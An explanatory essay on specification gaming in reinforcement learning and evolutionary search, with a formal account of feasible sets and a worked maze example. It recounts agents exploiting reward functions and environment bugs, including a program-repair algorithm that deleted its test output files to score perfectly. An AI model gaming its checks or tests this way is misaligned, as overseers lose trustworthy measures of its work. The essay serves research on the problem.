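# Simulator bugs and unintended affordances: why limiting an agent's actions rarely limits what its environment allows

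## What a designer restricts and what an environment permits

People who train software agents, programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, often try to prevent unwanted behavior by limiting what the agent can do. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close. They expected the arm to do little more than push a small box clumsily around a table, but the search algorithm produced movements that struck the box in a way that forced the fingers open around it, and the arm grasped the box anyway.

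The researchers had restricted the arm's commands, but what the arm could do also depended on the box, the table and the mechanics of the fingers, which nobody had restricted. Researchers have been surprised in the same way in physics simulators, video games, electronic circuits and the software environments in which language models work. The cause is sometimes a bug and sometimes a working feature that the designer overlooked.

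### The parts of a learning environment

Most of the documented cases come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward, a numerical score, as it can. The agent acts on an environment, which is always in some state (for the arm, the angles of its joints and the position of the box). When the agent issues an action (a torque for each motor, say), the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. The commands the agent can issue make up its action space. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the reward it collects over time.

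The transition function governs how the environment gets from one state to the next. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard notation P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. A designer can list every command in the action space, but designers rarely write out the transition function. When the environment is a simulator, a program that computes each state from the one before, the transition function is whatever that program computes, including its mistakes. Another layer of software, the wrapper, usually sits between the simulator and the learning algorithm. It passes actions along, resets the world after each trial, enforces boundaries and keeps the score. The learning algorithm doesn't distinguish between these layers, so P includes any quirks in the wrapper as well as the simulator's gravity.

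Some of the older cases, including the gripper, come from evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms start with a population of candidate controllers, then copy and randomly vary the ones that score well on a numerical measure called a fitness function. The same terms apply here, with a candidate controller as the policy and its fitness as the reward.

### Changing what pays and changing what is possible

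A designer usually knows a lot about how a task should be done that the goal doesn't specify. The designer can use that knowledge in two ways. One is incentive distortion, which means adding a penalty or a bonus to change which behavior is rewarded. The other is to restrict the feasible set, which is everything some policy can bring about given the action space and the environment's actual transition function. The designer can do this by removing commands, building a wall, or ending the trial when something goes wrong.

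*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that used both walls and a penalty to keep agents inside a simulated playground. The agents were learning to play hide-and-seek, and in early versions the playground had no edge. The hiders, who had a head start, learned to grab a movable wall and run backward with it forever, out of the seekers' sight, so they always won. The researchers enclosed the playground with walls and added a penalty for how far an agent strayed outside it, presumably in case the walls failed. The walls change the transition function, since an agent that runs into one should stop. The penalty lowers the reward for going far outside, but agents can still get there as easily as before.

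To penalize a specific side effect, the designer has to think of it first. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. The designer can penalize breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and "it may not be feasible to identify and penalize every possible disruption." The designer could instead penalize any change to the environment. The simplest way is to penalize the distance between the present state and the initial one, but this would give the robot a reason to resist natural changes and changes that people make. A better version compares the future under the robot's policy with the future if it had stood still, though standing still isn't really passive if the robot is holding something heavy.

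Restricting an agent's actions looks more secure than penalizing them, because there is no penalty to set wrongly. Khetarpal and colleagues show that an agent which considers fewer actions in each situation can plan faster and may need less data to learn a usable model of its world. But a short list of commands does not keep the consequences small. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a button that cuts the power to a million houses. An agent that can only press it or leave it alone has an action space of one bit, so empowerment, a common mathematical measure of an agent's influence, would rate its influence at one bit.

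### Why an outcome-only reward leaves so much to the environment

Suppose the robot with the box is rewarded only for getting the box to the far side of the room, and earns more the sooner it arrives. Two policies that deliver the box equally fast earn the same reward, even if one goes around the vase and the other goes through it. If going through the vase is a fraction of a second faster, it earns more. This kind of reward function scores only results, so it cannot exclude a method. The environment would have to do that, by making the method impossible or at least less rewarding.

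Designers rely on the environment in this way all the time, mostly without noticing. A person carrying a box across an office doesn't need to be told not to knock over vases. Human players of a game likewise respect constraints that nobody has programmed, out of common sense or long experience with physical objects. An agent, however, "is bound only by what is actually implemented," as Dharna and colleagues put it.

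Lehman and colleagues' collection includes an experiment in automatic program repair, in which an evolutionary algorithm called GenProg modified faulty programs. Each candidate scored higher the closer its output came to the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores, though they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the text files, so the test had nothing left to compare against and every candidate received a perfect score. The score rewarded a small difference between two outputs regardless of how a program achieved it, and the environment allowed any program to delete files.

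### Affordances, gaps and exploits

A word for what an environment lets an agent do already exists in psychology. The American psychologist James J. Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, defined the affordances of an environment as "what it offers the animal," for good or ill. They are relative to the animal. A surface at knee height affords sitting, but the knee height of a child is not that of an adult. A person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand and cannot grasp a ten-inch cube, because the hand does not span it. According to *Rediscovering Affordance* (2021), the definition on which most of Gibson's successors agreed makes affordances body-relative properties of the environment that matter to the animal's behavior. (Product designers use the word more narrowly, for uses that a person can readily perceive. That sense is no help here,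 since the affordances that cause trouble are the ones nobody perceived.)

People can reliably judge what their own surroundings allow them to do, such as whether they can step onto a stair of a given height. A designer has the harder job of judging what an environment allows for an agent that has a different body, or none, and will try a very large number of things. Gibson remarked that the natural world may offer many possibilities that no animal has yet used, and the same is true of a simulator and its agents.

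Khetarpal and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning. They give each action an intent, meaning the next states it is supposed to produce, and say that a state affords the action when the environment's actual response comes close enough to that intent. In a small grid world, every square affords "move left" except those along the left-hand wall. When the agent plans, it may treat the excluded combinations of state and action as impossible, which saves effort. This is sensible for planning, but it would be a mistake for a designer to treat those combinations as impossible too, because the environment still responds to an action that fails to achieve its intent. "Move left" beside a wall normally leaves the agent where it was, but if the wall is faulty, it might carry the agent through.

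The feasible set contains the outcomes that some policy can bring about under the environment's actual transition function. The intended feasible set contains the outcomes the designer believes some policy can bring about, given the transition function the designer has in mind. The gap consists of the outcomes that are in the feasible set but not in the intended one. An unintended affordance is whatever in the environment makes those outcomes possible, and an exploit is a behavior that earns reward by using an unintended affordance. Much of a gap may never matter, because the outcomes in it earn no reward. But a change of reward or a stronger learning algorithm can bring part of it into use after years.

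Even a careful designer generally cannot work out in advance the gap between what they restrict and what the environment permits. Lehman and colleagues cite a well-known result from theoretical computer science that the outcome of many programs cannot be predicted without running them. They also warn that once someone has explained an exploit, it tends to look in hindsight like something the experimenter should have foreseen.

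### Where gaps come from

The most obvious reason an environment permits what its designer meant to restrict is an implementation error, where the code doesn't enforce the rule the designer intended. The walls added to the hide-and-seek playground were meant to be solid, but the hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that made the physics engine let it pass through the wall, out of the seekers' reach.

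In other cases the code contains no error, but the designer assumed a rule and never wrote it down. The playground without an edge was one such case. Another was a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, in which the computer scientist William Punch worked with physicists who supplied a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms. The evolutionary algorithm returned arrangements with very low energy in which all the atoms sat at the same point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had not caught the case. The physicists patched the model, but the next run violated a different law, and they ended the collaboration. Neither side was clearly at fault, since the model had worked well as long as only physicists chose which arrangements to try.

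Finally, a gap can come from a real feature of the world that nobody considered. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used an evolutionary algorithm to configure transistors on a circuit board into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythmic signal, at 25 kilohertz. They deliberately left out capacitors, the components that normally set the rhythm. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, yet an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was working as a radio, with the board's tracks acting as an antenna that picked up waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The amplified signal was stable enough to pass during the two milliseconds in which the experiment measured the output. The forced-open gripper seems to be the same kind of case, although Lehman and colleagues list it among the bugs, because fingers that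 give way under a blow are not obviously an error.

The repair depends on the source. A programmer can correct faulty code, or add a missing rule once somebody notices it is missing. An experimenter can't change electromagnetism, so they have to shield the circuit or measure its output differently. In *Specification gaming*, an essay from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) answer the objection that simulator bugs are amusing but irrelevant to the real world, which has none. They attribute the problem to the designer's false assumptions, of which a bug is only one kind. For example, the designers of a system that manages road traffic might assume that the routing infrastructure has no security holes, probably not consciously but because the question "simply never occurred" to them.

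### How the cases came to be collected

For a long time researchers passed these stories on by word of mouth. A bug that spoils an experiment gets fixed, and the published paper describes the experiment that worked. Lehman and colleagues set out to change this for evolutionary computation. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 anecdotes representing the work of more than 50 researchers, with the submitters as co-authors. They kept misspecified fitness functions, where the experimenter asked for the wrong thing, apart from what they called unintended debugging, where the algorithm exploited a flaw in software or hardware. (Their remaining two groups hold happier surprises: solutions better than anyone expected, and solutions that resemble those of biology.)

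DeepMind's essay followed in April 2020 with a list of around 60 examples, compiled from earlier lists and other researchers' contributions. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues group all the examples under one heading because they count the training environment, as well as the reward, as part of the task specification. *AI Finds A Way*, of August 2026, presents itself as a sequel to the 2018 collection and shares two of its lead authors, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune. Krakovna is also a co-author. It contains 26 anecdotes from the work of over 100 researchers, 16 of them new accounts from the scientists themselves, and mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model will misbehave.

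These collections are strong evidence that gaps turn up in many kinds of environment and that experienced people fail to foresee them, especially because many of the accounts come from the people who were surprised. They can't be used to estimate how often gaps occur, because the editors chose the stories for being surprising and nobody has counted the environments in which nothing odd happened.

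Dharna and colleagues also distinguish agents that game the objective from agents that exploit weaknesses in the environment. The standard example of a gamed objective comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that an agent rewarded for game points circled a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. The game worked as its makers had built it, and the fault lay in using points as a stand-in for winning.

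It is not always clear whether an agent is gaming its reward or exploiting a weakness in its environment. In experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II, agents learned to leave the area where the wrapper let them control their units, after which the game's built-in computer player took over and fought the battle for them. Dharna and colleagues class this as a weakness in the environment because the researchers fixed it by changing the boundary logic. Had the researchers added a penalty instead, the same behavior would have counted as gaming the reward. It seems odd to classify a failure by how it was repaired. A more consistent test is what the designers believed was possible. OpenAI's researchers presumably knew that a boat could go around in circles, and were wrong only about how much reward it would earn by doing so. The StarCraft researchers had not anticipated that agents could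 hand the battle over to the built-in player.

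## The feasible set in formal terms, with a worked example

Comparing what designers believed possible with what was possible requires a way to describe everything a policy can bring about. The standard method in reinforcement learning theory describes each policy by how often the agent takes each action in each state. The feasible set is then a geometric figure with flat sides and corners. The transition function P determines where the sides lie, which is why deleting an action and fixing a bug have such different effects.

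### Describing a policy by its visits

The environment has finitely many states and actions. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 after 20 steps is worth 0.95²⁰, or about 0.358. One can also read the discount as a 5 percent chance, at every step, that the trial stops. Then 0.358 is the chance that the trial lasts long enough for the agent to collect the reward.

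The discounted state-action occupancy measure of a policy is a list with one number for every pair of a state s and an action a. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t),

where the sum runs over all steps from 0 onward. This is the expected number of times the agent takes a in s, with later occasions counting for less. (Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, multiply everything by 1 − γ so that the numbers add up to one. Nothing here depends on the choice.)

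The policy can be recovered from the list for every state the agent visits, because dividing η(s, a) by the total for s gives the probability of taking a in s. The division fails for states the agent never visits, but what the policy prescribes there has no effect on what happens. The list contains only information that is in the state description, so a broken vase shows up only if "vase broken" is part of that description.

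### The constraints that P imposes

Most lists of numbers are not the occupancy measure of any policy, because an agent cannot act in a state more often than it gets there. For every state s, the numbers must satisfy

Σₐ η(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) η(s′, a′),

where μ(s) is the probability that the trial starts in s, and the sum on the right runs over all pairs of a previous state s′ and an action a′. The left side is the total number of discounted visits to s. The right side counts the ways of getting there: the agent started in s, or it was in some s′, took some a′, and the environment moved it to s. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the equation as conservation of flow, since the discounted rate at which the process enters a state has to equal the rate at which it leaves.

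Milosevic and Scherf separate step 0, where μ gives the probability of being in s, from all later steps, where P gives that probability from the state and action one step earlier. Moving back one step takes a factor of γ out of the sum and leaves the occupancy measure inside it. Conversely, every list of non-negative numbers that satisfies the equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) relies on this standard result when it treats the occupancy measure, rather than the policy, as the solution to the problem. The lists that satisfy the equations therefore make up the feasible set.

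The action space determines which numbers are on the list, and the transition function P supplies the coefficients in the equations that connect them. The reward does not appear in this description.

### Why an optimizer ends up in a corner

Because the equations are linear, their solutions form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that usually has far more than three dimensions. Its corners correspond to the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. The occupancies of every other policy are a weighted average of the occupancies of deterministic policies.

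If r(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s, the expected discounted reward of a policy is the sum of r(s, a) · η(s, a) over all pairs. This sum is linear in the occupancies, so doubling the visits to a rewarding pair doubles what that pair contributes. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, and if several corners tie, every point between them ties as well. An optimizer that finds the best policy can therefore choose a single corner, including one that involves walking through a wall if that corner has the highest reward.

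*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the deterministic policies are exactly the corners of the feasible set. It also uses the fact that each corner is the unique optimum for some reward function. This matters for exploits because it means that any behavior a deterministic policy can produce, however strange, is optimal under some reward function, although no one may ever choose that function.

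The optimum can also jump when the reward changes gradually. Karwowski and colleagues rotated a reward function away from the true one and found that, past a critical angle, the best policy "snaps to a different endpoint." They also trained policies increasingly hard on such imperfect rewards in small artificial environments, and in 19.3 percent of their experiments the true reward rose and then fell. These experiments varied the reward in a fixed environment, whereas a bug moves the corners of the feasible set while the reward stays the same.

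None of this guarantees that training will find the best corner. The problem is linear in the occupancies, but the occupancies depend on a neural network's parameters in a very complicated way. Milosevic and Scherf point out that deep reinforcement learning always searches for a local optimum.

### What deleting an action does

Suppose the designer deletes an action b. Programmers usually do this with a mask. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) explains that the algorithm gives every action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The mask adds the logarithm of a number approaching zero to the deleted action's score, which drives its probability to zero. Every remaining policy then has η(s, b) = 0 in every state. The mask operates on the policy and leaves P unchanged.

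Deleting b forces some occupancies to zero. Because occupancies cannot be negative, this reduces the polytope to one of its faces, like reducing a cube to one of its squares. Every corner of that face is also a corner of the original polytope, so the deletion creates no new behavior. It removes only the policies that used b, and the others keep their occupancies and values. If the best remaining corner is another exploit, the optimizer selects it.

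The flow equation also implies that the total for an unwanted state u is zero under every remaining policy only if the trial never starts in u and no remaining policy ever takes an action that leads to u with positive probability. To confirm that u is excluded, the designer has to find every pair (s′, a′) for which P(u | s′, a′) is above zero, and the list of commands doesn't contain that information.

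Masks can exclude states when the designer has a model of the environment's dynamics. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes masks that restrict the agent to actions already proved safe. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) distinguishes masks that remove pointless actions, such as harvesting before anything has grown, from masks that keep only safe ones, and notes that work on safe masks typically uses the system's dynamics to verify each action. Such a proof holds for the dynamics used to derive it. If walls are solid in the designer's model, the proof will establish that an agent pushing against a wall stays on its own side.

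### When the designer's equations are the wrong ones

Write P̂ for the transition function the designer has in mind. The intended feasible set is the set of solutions to the flow equations with P̂ in place of P, and the gap consists of the occupancy measures that satisfy the actual equations but not the intended ones. (Software researchers draw a similar line between the state machine a programmer intends and the one the code implements.)

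A bug changes coefficients in the equations, which can remove intended outcomes from the feasible set as well as add new ones. If a bug prevents a door from ever opening, every outcome that requires going through it drops out of the feasible set, although the designer still expects those outcomes to be possible. A leaking wall adds outcomes by letting the agent through, and removes one because the agent can no longer lean on the wall and be sure of staying put.

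### A wall that sometimes lets the agent through

In an invented maze, the agent earns 1 when it reaches the goal, which ends the trial, and γ is 0.95. The designer knows of one route, which takes 20 steps and is worth 0.358. A wall stands 4 steps from the start, and the goal is 2 steps beyond it. The designer believes the wall is solid, but an error in the collision code lets the agent through with probability p each time it pushes diagonally against the wall. Otherwise, the agent stays where it was.

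Let V be the value of standing at the wall and pushing until the agent gets through. A push takes one step, which costs a factor of 0.95. With probability p the agent is then on the far side, 2 steps from the goal, a position worth 0.95². With probability 1 − p it is back where it started, in a position worth V. Therefore

V = 0.95 · [p · 0.95² + (1 − p) · V], which gives V = 0.95³p / (1 − 0.95(1 − p)).

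The walk to the wall discounts the reward by another factor of 0.95⁴, so from the start the exploit is worth 0.95⁷p / (1 − 0.95(1 − p)). At p = 0.2 this is 0.582, well above the honest route's 0.358. The two are equal when p is about 0.050, so the exploit is better even if the wall holds 94 times out of 100. The agent never has reason to give up after a failed push, because the failure returns it to the same state.

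The same numbers appear in the flow equations. Only the goal gives reward, so a policy's value is its discounted visits to the goal. At p = 0.2, the exploit policy makes about 3.39 discounted pushes at the wall. Multiplying by 0.95 and by 0.2 gives 0.645 discounted arrivals on the far side, and discounting over the two further steps to the goal leaves 0.582. In the designer's equations the coefficient is 0 instead of 0.2, so pushing never moves the agent across. Under those equations, an agent that walked to the wall and pushed forever would make about 16.3 discounted pushes. That behavior is in the intended feasible set but not the actual one, because each push has a one-in-five chance of moving the agent through the wall.

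The break-even value of p is lower than the value at which the two routes take equally long on average. At p = 0.06 the agent needs almost 17 pushes on average, which makes the trip about 23 steps long, slower than the honest route. It is still worth more, 0.392 against 0.358. Discounting removes 5 percent of the remaining value at each step, so an early breakthrough gains more than an equally large delay loses. An uncertain arrival time can therefore be worth more than a fixed one, even if its average is later.

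Now suppose the designer finds out about the trick and deletes the diagonal move, but two successive straight moves have the same effect. The first leaves the agent pressed slightly into the surface, and the second either carries it through, with probability p, or puts it back. Each attempt now takes two steps instead of one, and the exploit is worth 0.95⁸p / (1 − 0.95²(1 − p)).

| Chance p per attempt | Honest route | Diagonal push | Two straight moves |
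|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.233 |
| 0.1 | 0.358 | 0.482 | 0.353 |
| 0.2 | 0.358 | 0.582 | 0.477 |
| 0.5 | 0.358 | 0.665 | 0.604 |

At p = 0.2, the exploit loses about a fifth of its value but is still the best policy. At p = 0.1, it is worth slightly less than the honest route. The deletion raises the break-even p from about 0.050 to about 0.103, so it changes the optimal policy when p is between those values. But it does this by lowering the exploit's value, as a penalty would, and the far side of the wall is still reachable. If p = 0.1 and the honest route is made one step longer, that route's value falls to 0.341 and the exploit is again the best policy.

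The second version of the exploit depends on a state, "pressed slightly into the wall," that was probably not on the designer's map. Anyone drawing the maze would mark squares and treat the agent as being in the same square before and after the first straight move. But the simulator tracks a more precise position and uses it to compute the next step. The flow equations have to use the simulator's states, and a designer can get these wrong as easily as the transitions between them.

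### Unintended affordances in terms of intent

The wall also helps to make precise what an unintended affordance is. Formally, the intent that Khetarpal and colleagues give each action a is a map I_a that assigns to each state s a desired probability distribution over next states. The environment satisfies the intent to degree ε in state s if

d(I_a(s), P(· | s, a)) ≤ ε,

where d is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common, so a smaller ε is a stricter standard. Given a set of intents, the affordance is a set of state-action pairs in which the environment satisfies the corresponding intent to degree ε.

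The definition doesn't specify who has the intent, so we can also check where the environment satisfies an intent that the designer never wrote down, such as "from beside the wall, get to the other side." An unintended affordance is a state-action pair that satisfies such an intent under P but not to the same degree under P̂. The distance between the intent and what a diagonal push produces is 1 with a solid wall and 1 − p with the leaking wall, or 0.8 when p = 0.2.

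A distance of 0.8 is a poor match, so anyone screening single actions with a reasonable standard, say ε = 0.1, would conclude that the wall doesn't afford passage, even though the exploit is the best policy in the maze. The screening fails because the agent can try again. In *Temporally Abstract Partial Models*, Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) extend intents to options, which are courses of action with their own policy and a rule for when to stop. The intent of an option is a desired distribution over whole trajectories, though they expect that most useful intents in practice will concern where the option ends. The option "push diagonally up to eleven times, stopping once through" ends on the far side with probability 0.91, which meets the standard of 0.1. A longer option made only of straight moves also meets it, but a check of any one straight move would find nothing, because the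 first never takes the agent through.

Keeping the errors in P̂ small also guarantees little unless they are very small. Khetarpal and colleagues (2020) prove that an agent planning with intents in place of the true transition function loses at most 2εγR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward and ε is the largest error for any state and action. If P̂ replaces the intents, the same bound limits how much an optimizer can gain by departing from the policy the designer expects. With γ = 0.95 and R = 1, the bound is 760ε. No policy in the maze can earn more than 1, so the bound excludes no possible gain unless the designer's probabilities are correct to within about 0.0013 for every state and action. The bound covers the worst case, and most errors do far less harm, but an error of 0.2 at one wall added 0.224 to the value of the best policy.

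### Is the reward or the environment at fault?

The 2016 paper that introduced the vase and the power button describes a similar hypothetical failure, in which an agent discovers a buffer overflow, a type of memory error, in the code that computes its reward. For the agent, the paper argues, the overflow is part of how the environment works rather than a bug, and using it is as valid a strategy as any other. The flow equations likewise contain only the actual transition function, and nothing in them marks the 0.2 at the wall as a mistake. A learning algorithm would need more information about what the designer wanted in order to avoid the wall. The paper's account of the agent seems right to me, but it can't help locate the fault, because a coefficient is wrong only by comparison with P̂.

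Krakovna and colleagues make that comparison. They call the underlying problem "a failure of abstraction" and give the example of a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. In formal terms, the abstraction is P̂, and it fails wherever it differs from P. This definition is accurate but broad, since P̂ is wrong in countless places in any complicated environment. Nearly all of these errors are harmless because no policy that uses them earns more than the intended one.

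They also hold that there is no objective way to tell undesirable gaming from a desirable new solution such as Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 to the astonishment of human experts. The formal account does somewhat better here. The rules of Go are exact, so P̂ and P are the same and Move 37 was in the intended feasible set, while the sliding robot's solution was outside it. But the account cannot distinguish Move 37 from another of their examples, in which a robot arm was rewarded for the height of the bottom face of a red Lego block and flipped the block over instead of stacking it on a blue one. Everyone knows that blocks can be turned over, so this surprising solution was also in the intended set, and only the designers' wishes make it a failure and Move 37 a success.

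As the StarCraft case showed, Dharna and colleagues classify failures by how they were fixed. They say the hiders who ran away forever could easily have been classed as a flawed objective, but they classed them as an environmental weakness because the researchers changed both the reward and the environment. These changes differ formally, since a new reward leaves the polytope alone and changes which corner is optimal, whereas a new wall moves the polytope's sides. But a team can nearly always choose either fix. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, observe that any deterministic policy is optimal under some reward function, such as one that gives 0 for the action the policy takes in each state and −1 for every other action. As long as the intended route is still feasible, some reward will make it optimal again, so classifying by repair would turn any simulator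 bug into a reward failure if the team happened to fix it by changing the reward.

Such a reward is not much use in practice, since whoever writes it must already know the right action in every state. Skalse and Abate call the problem rather trivial if a reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, because some such reward exists for any deterministic policy. They prefer to require that a reward rank all policies correctly, since it is often impossible to find the optimal policy in complex environments. A more realistic repair is to change an existing reward as little as possible so that every nearly optimal deterministic policy avoids a set of forbidden actions. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) proved that finding even an approximately minimal change is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in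 all cases.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some sets of acceptable behaviors, no reward of the usual kind exists, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) recounts one of their examples, which has two states and two actions. The acceptable policies are the two that choose different actions in the two states. Geometrically, the four deterministic policies are the corners of a quadrilateral, with the acceptable two diagonally opposite each other. If both earn the maximum, so does every point on the line between them, including where it crosses the other diagonal. The two unacceptable corners must then earn the maximum too.

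Skalse and Abate identify another limit by proving that ordinary rewards typically cannot express what they call modal tasks, which concern what the agent could have done as well as what it did. One example is the instruction that the agent should always be able to return to the start. "The agent must be unable to get through this wall" has the same form. A reward can make passing through the wall a worse choice, but P determines whether the agent is able to do so.

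The earlier test, based on what the designers believed was possible, does not depend on the repair. It keeps the reward fixed and identifies the policy that would have been best if P̂ had been correct. In the maze, with a solid wall, that policy is the honest route, so the reward was adequate and the environment was at fault. In CoastRunners, the best policy is still to circle the lagoon, so the reward was at fault. By the same test, the reward was also at fault in another StarCraft II case that Dharna and colleagues report. The designers rewarded damage to enemy shields, but some enemies' shields grow back, and the agents learned to let the shields recover so they could damage them again. Regenerating shields are an ordinary feature of the game, which the designers presumably knew about.

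Dharna and colleagues rightly insist that nobody can judge a reward without looking at the environment. They suggest that the boat would probably not have learned to circle without the lagoon. Expected reward is a product of rewards and occupancies, so changing either can change the optimum. The test is meant only to determine which of the two the designer had misjudged.

The builders' model of the environment, P̂, doesn't always settle whether the reward or the environment was at fault. If the builders of the hide-and-seek playground knew that its floor went on forever, then running away was already the best policy under P̂, and the reward was at fault. If they pictured an ordinary playground with an edge, the environment was at fault. Quite possibly they pictured neither, and P̂ didn't cover that case. The definition used here excludes outcomes that nobody thought of from the intended feasible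 set, so the missing edge counts as a fault of the environment. That classification follows from a convention about unspecified cases, not from anything the builders believed.

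## Why removing an action often leaves the outcome reachable

Removing an action leaves an outcome reachable if another sequence of actions also leads to it. In the best-known cases, that sequence relied on something the designers had not counted as one of the agent's controls, such as momentum, a collision or stray radio waves.

### An arm without a gripper and an arm without a motor

Ecarlat and colleagues began their experiment before disabling the gripper. They wanted a collection of controllers that would move a small box to as many different places on a table as possible. They used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that divides the possible outcomes into cells and keeps the best controller found for each cell. Lehman and colleagues report that, with the gripper working, the arm could grasp the box and even launch it into a basket.

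After the team disabled the gripper, the arm could still grasp the box. It pushed the box toward its base, drew the gripper in too, and then swept the gripper across the table so fast that the box forced the fingers apart and ended up between them. The impact opened the fingers without an "open" command, and presumably something in the hand still pressed them together without a "close" command. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions.

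An algorithm that maximizes a single reward looks for a way of grasping only if grasping raises that reward. MAP-Elites keeps a controller for every new place where the box ends up, so it comes close to mapping everywhere the box can go. If the designers wrongly thought an outcome was impossible, the algorithm fills a cell of the map that they expected to stay empty.

Moriarty and Miikkulainen (1996) accidentally removed a capability from a simulated robot arm, OSCAR-6, while evolving neural networks to steer it to a target point in midair. After they switched to a modified version of the simulator, evolution took five times as long as they expected. They watched the arm and found that the modification had completely disabled its main motor, so it could no longer turn directly toward distant targets. The evolved networks instead turned the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped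 it back, and inertia swung the whole robot around. The networks repeated this movement until the arm reached the target.

The difference in speed was probably essential. If the base had turned without resistance, the slow and fast movements would have canceled out and left the arm where it began. With some friction in the joint, a slow turn of the elbow is too gentle to move the base, but a fast turn drags it along. Friction and inertia together turned the base in place of a motor, though neither was listed as a command.

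The dead motor made a successful policy harder to find, but the arm could still reach the targets. The fault went unnoticed for a while because the arm still completed its task, and the only sign of it was slower evolution.

### Circuits that used more than their components

Bird and Layzell deliberately left capacitors out of the experiment that produced the evolved radio, hoping to force the algorithm to build a precise timer in some less obvious way. They were interested in how evolution builds new sense organs out of old parts, as when the jaw bones of earlier animals became the small bones of the mammalian ear (*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, 2002).

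According to Dharna and colleagues, the fitness function rewarded a circuit for producing any measurable signal, more for coming close to the target frequency, and still more for holding that frequency steady. The first reward was meant to give the algorithm some noise that it could refine into an oscillation. But it also rewarded circuits that amplified existing signals, including radio waves from nearby computers, so the timing that capacitors would have set came from outside the circuit.

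In other runs, some circuits did oscillate by themselves, though Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) quotes the two researchers as saying that it had "proved difficult to clarify exactly how" they worked. The circuits may have used the small capacitance, or ability to store charge, that every wire and transistor has. The experimenters could leave out only the components they thought of as capacitors, so some capacitance remained.

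Adrian Thompson also found that a circuit could behave differently from its diagram. He evolved the connections on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal wiring software can change, to tell a high-frequency square wave from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations, the chip did so perfectly. To find out how, Thompson switched off all the elements that had no connection to the main powered circuit. Those elements did nothing on the diagram, so he expected no effect, but the circuit performed worse. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to subtle electromagnetic coupling between parts that no wire joined. The circuit also depended on that chip's manufacturing peculiarities and on the temperature of the laboratory.

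These two experiments are the best evidence that gaps also exist outside simulators. Each candidate circuit ran on real hardware, so the transition function was physics, which has no bugs. There was still a gap because the designers modeled the circuit as a diagram of components and connections, which left out the air in the room and the fields around the wires.

The radio suggests that some gaps exist only outside simulators. *adaptive machines*, a page from the arts and research group FoAM, compares it with an electrochemical "ear" that the British cybernetician Gordon Pask had built decades earlier. Both devices took shape in a real environment, from parts that had no assigned function and responded to many kinds of stimulus. The page argues that such a process is hard to reproduce in simulation and that only unconstrained physical systems can construct new sensors. That seems right for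 the radio, since a simulated board would have picked up nothing from the neighboring computers unless a programmer had included them in the simulation.

Gaps in the physical world are harder for a search to find than gaps in a simulator, at least for machines that move. An evolutionary algorithm can test thousands of small circuits on a real board fairly quickly, but the same number of trials with a walking robot would take a long time and break a lot of robots.

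### Walking without feet

Cully and colleagues (2015) wanted a six-legged robot to recover from damage in under two minutes. Before any damage, they used MAP-Elites and a simulator to build a large collection of gaits, sorted by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground. A damaged robot could then try gaits from the collection until one worked.

The algorithm searched for the fastest gait for every combination of the six fractions. The team thought one combination, zero for all six feet, was impossible to fill, but the algorithm filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. They had left the first few tenths of a second out of the measurement so they could judge the gait once it had settled. The team had ruled out an outcome, contact between feet and floor, without removing any motor commands. They assumed this would also rule out walking, but the robot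 could push against the ground with its elbows instead.

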